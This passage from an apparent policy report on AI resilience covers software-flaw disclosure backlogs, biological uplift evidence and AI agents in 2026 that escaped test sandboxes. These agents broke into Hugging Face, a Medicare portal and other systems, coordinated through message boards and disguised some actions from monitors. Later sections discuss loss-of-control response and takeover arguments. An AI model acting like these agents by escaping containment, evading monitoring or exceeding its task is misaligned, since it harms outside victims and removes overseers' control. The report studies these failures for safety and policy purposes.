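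Some partners fixed their own software quickly. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in an earlier version. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* describes another Anthropic product, which finds flaws in business customers' code and proposes fixes. Its users fixed 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks.

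Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which small teams, often volunteers, maintain. Companies and governments rely on it heavily. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to these teams. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

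| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview 4 to 7 months after Mythos Preview was announced, it will appear between August and November 2026. The buffer was long enough for Firefox but probably far too short for much open-source software.

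The real backlog may be smaller, because maintainers do not always tell Anthropic when they have fixed a flaw. Some of the flaws are also minor or doubtful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and 6 described minor ones.

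VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, calling it a "staggering failure" that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings while its public register listed only 217 fixes. This comparison exaggerates the problem because Anthropic's count of candidates includes every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, as *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about. The register also lists far fewer fixes than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not update the register between May and early September. Outsiders cannot easily resolve such differences, which supports security expert Schneier's complaint in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic gives too few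 details and asks people to trust it.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But few attackers would have had a comparable model in those months, and attacks would also be rare if the buffer was working.

In its first update on the project, Anthropic said the bottleneck was a shortage of people to check reports and write repairs. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It therefore launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The tool speeds up reporting but gives more work to maintainers, who were already short of time. Paying maintainers would probably achieve more than building a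 better model for finding flaws.

Once a repair is written, each hospital or water company still has to install it. Attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw, so organisations that update slowly may be in more danger for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient because schools, hospitals and small government agencies need help too, not just technology companies.

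### Biology needs a longer buffer

There is less evidence on how much AI helps would-be biological attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite tests on which models without safeguards outperformed expert virologists. But those tests use written questions, and making a virus also takes manual skill.

The research group Active Site tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in a randomised trial published in 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 per cent) and five in the other group (about 7 per cent) completed the core steps. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the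 AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. Because only nine people completed the core steps, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Developers have released much more capable models since then. The trial also does not show how much AI would help someone with a biology degree, who is a more likely attacker.

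Kapoor and Narayanan think that because the practical steps are difficult, society can intervene at them, for instance by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI. But most biological defences take longer to develop or deploy than the open-weight lag. Even the first COVID-19 vaccine took most of a year, and the new American rules on DNA screening will take about as long to come fully into force. Installing air cleaning in most public buildings would take many years.

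The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, where a well-staffed company can fix hundreds of flaws in a few weeks. A narrow restriction also sacrifices fewer benefits. Developers could remove detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from a model before publishing it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that even this would hinder students and scientists who study disease, so verified researchers would need access to a fuller version.

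Özcan and colleagues propose something similar for open-weight models generally. Developers would publish a model only after a risk assessment had shown that society could manage the dangers, and would give limited access to models that did not pass. The assessment has to cover what a model could do without its safeguards, because users can remove them on purpose or weaken them by accident when they retrain the model for an innocent task. The falling cost of training also limits how long any such policy can remain effective, so work on biological defences that take a long time to develop has to start well before a model can help with an attack.

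### Resilience programmes

Official support for resilience has grown. A paper from RAND (2026), an American research organisation, proposes making resilience the central goal of AI policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly important in the coming months. It also treats the response to Mythos-level hacking as practice for later generations of models.

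Funding for this work is harder to assess. Microsoft and OpenAI started a Societal Resilience Fund in 2024 with $2 million. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a commitment of $25 billion to health and AI resilience. The announcement did not say how the foundation would divide the money or when it would spend it, so the amount for resilience may be much less than $25 billion. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation and most of the rest to cutting emissions.

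The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws on their own. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. Automatic repairs could help the maintainers who are struggling with Anthropic's reports, if they can trust a repair without spending hours checking it.

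Other researchers are trying to measure whether countries are prepared. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps during and just after an attack, such as how quickly organisations install repairs. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security staff. The first and third groups mix prevention with resilience.

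They tried the framework on Australia using public data. The results suggested that the country should improve its medical stockpiles, screen purchases of dangerous chemical and biological materials, and get government offices to follow basic security practices. They did not calculate an overall score, because nobody has established what an adequate level would be. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies and AI agents.

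Much of the biological data came from the Global Health Security Index, which ranked the United States first just before COVID-19. Indicators for AI could mislead in the same way if they record that a plan or agency exists without testing whether it works.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) concludes that efforts to build resilience to AI are uneven and largely untested. Some tests would be cheap. For example, a government could send an urgent software patch to a sample of hospitals and water companies and record which had installed it after a week, a month and four months. It would then know which could use a four-month buffer and which would need help before the next buffer began.

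## How have safeguards and responses performed when AI agents went wrong?

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. The companies were testing or training the agents, so this was a different problem from misuse by people. If the hazard event is an agent's first unauthorised entry into an outside system, prevention includes the barriers around the agent and any monitoring that stops it before it gets in. Resilience is what the victim and the developer do afterwards to limit the damage, such as replacing stolen passwords.

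### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it in July were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. To pass a task, an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks and that some of these may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up on them.

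The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could all reach one internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 July they found a way to reach the internet through it, and they also used it as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

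The agents found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and combined them with flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The damage to customers was small. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to tests like ExploitGym.

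METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, but they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task but attacked it anyway.

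### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package server | A team noticed, but the incident managers did not understand the problem even in July |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
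| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the server, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Fixed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route | Did not notice for 11 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Stopped the test and connected it to the break-in |

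Staff would probably have prevented the attack if they had stopped the test on 27 June and investigated fully before restarting it. The monitoring worked that time, but the people who received the alert misjudged it. Similarly, before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer's warning about a stuck valve never reached the operators who needed it.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other, but both protections failed because they depended on the same package server. The agents' records were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

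OpenAI has since removed the server from its research environment, put two separate layers of network controls around risky tests, and expanded the automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It claims its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this attack, so the claim is weak evidence about how they would handle a new kind of behaviour.

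METR's investigation cannot show whether OpenAI responded well, because OpenAI's detection and repairs were outside its scope. Three researchers spent six days at the company. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from it that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

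### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company explains that an AI system for sorting security alerts had flagged it. By 16 July, staff had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. They also used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days.

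Staff first tried to do this analysis with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. Safeguards meant to prevent attacks had therefore hindered the response to one. Identity checks could reduce this problem by giving known defenders fuller access, but the checks would have to be in place before an attack. The episode is also a reason not to restrict open-weight models broadly, since defenders may need those models too.

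It is hard to know how much Hugging Face's response limited the damage. METR found that many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and activity then declined. The break-in had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

OpenAI took longer to contain its agents. They kept attacking the company's own network after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, and on 19 July they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI began shutting them out the next day. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

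### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agent read non-public files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

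The delays were long. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs them from emails released to parliament, using Australian time:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI records the break-in during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
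| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in, partly because it had to search billions of runs. It then waited at least another 29 days before telling anyone in the Australian government, a delay it could have avoided with a phone call. If the agent had found patient records or left the portal open to others, that delay could have been harmful.

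The government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why government systems had not detected the break-in. The government set up a taskforce and planned to move the portal's data to a better-protected site.

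On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, the earliest of which took place in April. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had configured the tests wrongly, and that a malicious software package made by one model had run on 15 systems. A configuration mistake can leave a gap in the barrier around an agent before the agent does anything, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to find flaws in their barriers. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

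### Disclosed incidents are a selected sample

Nobody outside the companies knows how often agents break out. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested his claims, and OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety.

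Outsiders have found some cases of agents going wrong. In one, agents used a German wiki as a message board, and the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that OpenAI knew about the activity, though it had apparently not disclosed it. Fortune (2026) also reports that researchers found agents leaving each other links on a chemistry wiki. Both wikis kept public records of changes, which a private company's network would not.

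The known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often safeguards fail. They leave out break-ins that nobody noticed or disclosed, so the true number of break-ins is higher. They also leave out most of the occasions when a barrier held or a monitor stopped an agent early, because those rarely make the news. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September. That number is not directly comparable with California's 80, because an incident under investigation may turn out to be harmless.

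### Training pauses and the September escape

After these incidents, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's new safeguards were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until staff intervened. Detection was much faster than in July, when it took 11 days, but stopping the agent still took too long. OpenAI's August plan expected staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert.

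OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents attack the defences around its training systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. A pause like this lets a company look for flaws while its most dangerous models are not running. It is unknown how many flaws remain. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that an earlier review had found several more, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

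Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. Cancelling a release protects customers and the public from the model's mistakes in everyday use, but it would not have prevented the break-ins described here, because they all happened during the companies' own testing and training. In November the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia reported that the release of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, though OpenAI had not linked any delay to the incidents.

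### Reporting, audits and the line to China

Reporting laws might shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case. California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Under the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, the deadline is between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm.

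If counted from 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have brought the Medicare notice forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by almost four weeks. But neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the break-in. California's law might not have applied, since loss of control generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A report to California also does not automatically reach the victim in Australia. A law designed for such cases would cover any unauthorised access and require the developer to tell the victim directly.

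Learning from incidents requires investigating them as well as reporting them. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR is asking companies to track such cases systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would need to run the models and analyse the training data.

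OpenAI has taken a step towards outside audits with a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to its internal systems. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September also includes outside audits, but it is voluntary. California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their bill before passing it.

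An incident that crosses a border could also be mistaken for an attack by a government. Schneier thinks that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, it would have caused an international crisis. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. A government could use it to explain that an attack was an accident, but only once it knew that a company in its own country was responsible. In July, OpenAI itself did not know it was responsible until nine days after the attack began.

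### Resilience as a national advantage

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects accidents like these to recur. He applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI agents, which act quickly inside systems that are already complex. He mainly argues that countries compete for the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that adopts advanced AI later but handles its failures better could therefore overtake the leader.

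For example, suppose country A gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI and loses $40 billion a year to accidents. Country B starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $20 billion a year. By the end of A's eighth year, both have a net gain of $480 billion, and B is ahead from then on. The result depends on how late B starts and how much less it loses to accidents. If B started five years late, it would not catch up until the end of A's 20th year, and A might use its early gains to increase its lead.

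The example also assumes that each country bears the harm from its own accidents. Hugging Face and the Australian government did not run the agents that broke into their systems. Jackson recognises that a country is exposed to other people's AI as well as its own, which is a good reason to build defences. But this exposure also weakens developers' competitive incentive to be careful, because part of the harm falls on others, so liability and reporting rules would still be needed.

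The evidence is mixed on his view that such accidents are inevitable. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by acting on its own alerts. But another agent escaped in September, after the company spent two months strengthening its defences.

### Running essential services without AI

Accidents could do far more damage if electricity and water companies come to depend on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks that they still struggle with. They want operators and governments to apply established methods for managing the risks of new technology now, before AI is so embedded that changing course becomes too expensive. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, although experience with the internet gives planners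 some idea of what to expect.

Pendleton and his co-authors also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. This could create a common-cause failure. For example, a power cut could disable the data centre running the AI that a grid operator relies on to restore power. Backup generators at the data centre would help, as would a way to restore power without the AI.

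Such a fallback worked in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. The power companies restored it within hours by sending staff to switch the equipment back on by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they employed people who knew how to use them. Pendleton and his co-authors expect AI to replace some human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. A utility could test whether it still has enough skilled staff by switching off its AI systems in a planned exercise and running the service by hand.

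## Does resilience help where recovery may be impossible?

Resilience cannot help after an irrecoverable loss, but it can help when the hazard event is an earlier failure that might lead to one. Mirror bacteria that reached the soil would probably cause such a loss almost every time, so nearly all the effort should go into prevention. Researchers disagree about how often people could recover after AI systems escaped human control.

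The risk of ruin, meaning an irrecoverable loss for a whole society, also adds up over time in a way that the risk of ordinary losses does not. Suppose a society can take a gamble each year that has a 99 per cent chance of making it 5 per cent richer and a 1 per cent chance of ruining it. The average gain is about 4 per cent. If 100 societies each took the gamble once, about one would collapse and the others would gain. But a society that takes it every year has only a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of lasting a century.

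Halving the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent still leaves a 39 per cent chance of ruin over the century. To last much longer, the society has to keep lowering the risk. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a twentieth every year, the total chance of ruin would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long the society continued.

Wildavsky's trial and error suits the 100 separate societies, because the survivors can learn from the one that collapsed. In his "rule of sacrifice", he also assumes that only parts of the system fail. Neither idea supports a trial that risks the whole system.

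### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop a natural area if it could not undo the development. Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in its first year. By the end of that year, people will know how much the canyon it would flood is worth to them. After that, the dam is equally likely to bring another $100 million of net benefit or $80 million of net harm.

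| Decision | Average result |
|---|---|
| Build now | $20 million |
| Wait a year, then build only if the news is good | $50 million |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then build | $10 million |

Building the dam now looks worthwhile, but waiting is worth $30 million more, even to a government that cares only about the average outcome. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Publishing an AI model's parameters is like building the dam, because a developer can postpone it but not undo it.

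The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning. If nobody studies the canyon, waiting only loses the first year's income. Waiting can also close off options, as it would for the patients in Wildavsky's example of a banned drug.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail for catastrophes such as extreme climate change. This happens when the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size grows, a pattern known as a fat tail. The table compares two invented risks. In the first, a disaster ten times as large is 100 times less likely, while in the second it is only five times less likely.

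| Damage | Probability, falling fast | Expected loss | Probability, falling slowly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | 1% | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | $1 billion | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| $100 trillion | 0.0001% | $0.1 billion | 0.04% | $40 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.000001% | $0.01 billion | 0.008% | $80 billion |

When probability falls slowly as disasters get larger, the rarest disaster accounts for most of the expected loss, so the total depends on how large a disaster the analyst includes. Weitzman showed that a lack of data tends to produce this pattern, known as a fat tail. Nobody has lived through extreme warming, for example, so nobody can rule out very bad outcomes. His model also uses a common assumption about risk aversion, under which harm grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these imply that society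 should give up almost anything for a little protection.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this conclusion depends on assuming that the harm can grow without limit. Weitzman accepted that an analyst has to set a limit, and that the answer depends heavily on which limit they choose. He also listed other possible catastrophes with similar features, including asteroids, biotechnology and runaway computer systems. A society cannot give up almost everything to prevent each of them. His argument is more useful as a warning against leaving the worst cases out of a calculation because they seem unlikely.

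### Precautionary principles

Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed a rule for such cases in 2014. They would forbid any activity that could do irreversible harm that spreads worldwide until its supporters showed it was safe. They excluded nuclear power, arguing that a meltdown does mostly local damage, but included genetically modified crops because living things can spread. Many biologists objected to including the crops, because people had eaten them for years without apparent harm. Anyone applying the rule still has to judge whether a path to ruin is realistic, because people can imagine one for almost any new technology.

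The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that a rule against anything that might do serious harm would forbid every choice, including doing nothing. For example, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, and Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the fossil fuels burned in its place caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

Sunstein preferred a narrower principle for catastrophes. When people cannot estimate the probabilities, he argued, they should guard against the worst case unless the precaution is too expensive or creates a comparable danger. A ban on making mirror bacteria easily passes this test. A ban on advanced AI is harder to justify because it could delay medical treatments for millions of people. If only some countries obeyed it, it might also leave a powerful technology to the rest.

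### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if a technology let almost anyone destroy a city. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, but he asked readers to imagine that a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it.

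Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued research will eventually produce an invention that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless it became far better at policing individuals and at global cooperation. He did not claim to know that it was true.

The policing would have to be so thorough because even a small yearly risk accumulates. Suppose one person a year tries to use the technology in a way that would end civilisation, and the police stop 99 per cent of attempts. The chance that an attempt succeeds within a century is again 63 per cent. The police would have to stop 99.95 per cent of attempts to lower that chance to 5 per cent. Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officers step in when software detects something suspicious. He recognised that such a system could entrench a tyranny, which might also be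 an irrecoverable loss.

Better defences would reduce the need for surveillance. If society could contain nine out of ten attacks that got past the police, the police could miss ten times as many and keep the century's risk at 5 per cent, though they would still need to stop about 99.5 per cent of attempts.

### The argument that the first failure would be final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would not recover from losing control of an AI much more intelligent than people. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so they cannot choose a system's goals exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system with slightly wrong goals and far greater abilities than people would take over the resources people need to live. Researchers can test safety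 methods only on systems too weak to take over, and if those methods then failed on a stronger system, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to space probes, which engineers can rarely repair after launch. But engineers who lose a probe can build another. The argument depends on a sharp divide between systems too weak for people to learn anything useful from and systems too strong to stop. If there are many systems in between, people could recover from some serious failures.

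Their MIRI colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) reach similar conclusions about policy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI that greatly surpasses people. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and control over chips needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They would eventually use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. They also argue from option value that even people who see no need for a halt could want the ability to call one.

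Barnett and Scher are also pessimistic about investing in defensive technology as an alternative. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think biological weapons favour the attacker. This argument is mainly about terrorists using open-weight models, and respirators and clean air might partly offset the attacker's advantage. But the argument would also apply to a hostile AI that could get the same weapons, and such an AI could adapt to the defences.

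Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the danger from someone who deliberately tries to reach every survivor "agency risk". Unlike an asteroid, an intelligent adversary can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Suppose there are 100 shelters, each with a 10 per cent chance of surviving an asteroid's aftermath. If their failures are independent, the chance that none survives is about 0.003 per cent. But an adversary with a good method of finding shelters could use it to destroy them all. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the method works on every shelter, the chance that none survives stays at 50 per cent or more even after another 100 are built.

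Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still think isolated, permanently staffed underground refuges might help. An AI might also not try to find survivors. If people were dying because it had taken their land and electricity, the survivors would face a ruined environment but would not be hunted, and stored food could help them much as it would after an asteroid impact.

### Failures that people could still stop

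Gruetzemacher (2026) says in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that researchers have neglected what to do after an AI escapes control, partly because many assume nothing could be done. He uses a definition of loss of control that includes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as impossible ones. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

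Gruetzemacher separates accidents from cases in which an AI resists control, and matches the response to the severity:

| Severity | If the AI resists control | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: one site at most | Isolate the system and watch it more closely | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| Class 1: limits on infrastructure | Disconnect networks, shut down data centres | Emergency shutdowns by regulators |
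| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Cut power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

Circuit-breakers, which trip automatically and are easy to reset, suit accidents. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, as it did four times in March 2020. But circuit-breakers can backfire. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. An AI that resists control might also anticipate a threshold it knows about, and stay just below it. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to authorise each step against such an AI and to keep those steps in place until they have removed the threat, because restoring the power or the network earlier could restart the incident.

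He describes two kinds of resilience. The first keeps incidents manageable by making it physically impossible for any AI to block certain human decisions. For instance, robots could stop working unless they regularly received coded permission from equipment that people control, and power stations could have shutdown switches that no software can override. The second makes emergency shutdowns survivable, with reserves of food, medicine and backup power.

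The second kind affects the decision to act. Suppose a regional power cut would kill 10,000 people, and a rogue AI would kill a million if nobody cut the power. If the power cut is certain to work, officials should order it once they think there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the threat is real. Preparations that reduce the deaths from a power cut to 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.1 per cent, so officials could act earlier and on weaker evidence. They would also order more shutdowns that turned out to be unnecessary, but many of the preparations would help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm too.

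The first kind is more doubtful, because it assumes that some systems would remain secure against an AI far more intelligent than their designers. Gruetzemacher relies on RAND research for the claim that even such an AI could not break physical or mathematical limits. But a power station's software may contain mistakes, and an AI could try to persuade the staff to help it. He acknowledges the danger of persuasion, but hopes at least to force an AI to use methods that are likely to fail. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that successful protection would also work against a government or company that tried to seize power with an obedient AI.

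If an AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be poor. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three for RAND: damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that he found none of them reliable. The first two would do enormous damage to people who depend on electronics and communications. A specialised AI would probably need as much freedom as the one it was fighting, as Gruetzemacher notes, so people might lose control of it too. These weaknesses are a strong reason to act before an AI has spread.

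### Would warnings come early enough?

If failures become gradually more serious, people can learn from the small ones, but only if they respond faster than the danger grows. Suppose the first serious incident does $1 billion of damage, and the damage the newest systems could do doubles every four months. By the time governments respond, an incident could do $8 billion of damage if they take one year and $64 billion if they take two.

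The attack on Hugging Face was one such warning. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He is guessing about future abilities and does not calculate a probability, but if his timeline is right, governments would have very little time.

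Warnings may also be hard to interpret. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts disagree on which signs matter most, and that models may behave differently in tests than in real use. Developers who correct the failures they can see still leave hidden ones in place. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his plan. He suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to recognise than minor ones, but accepts that some could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

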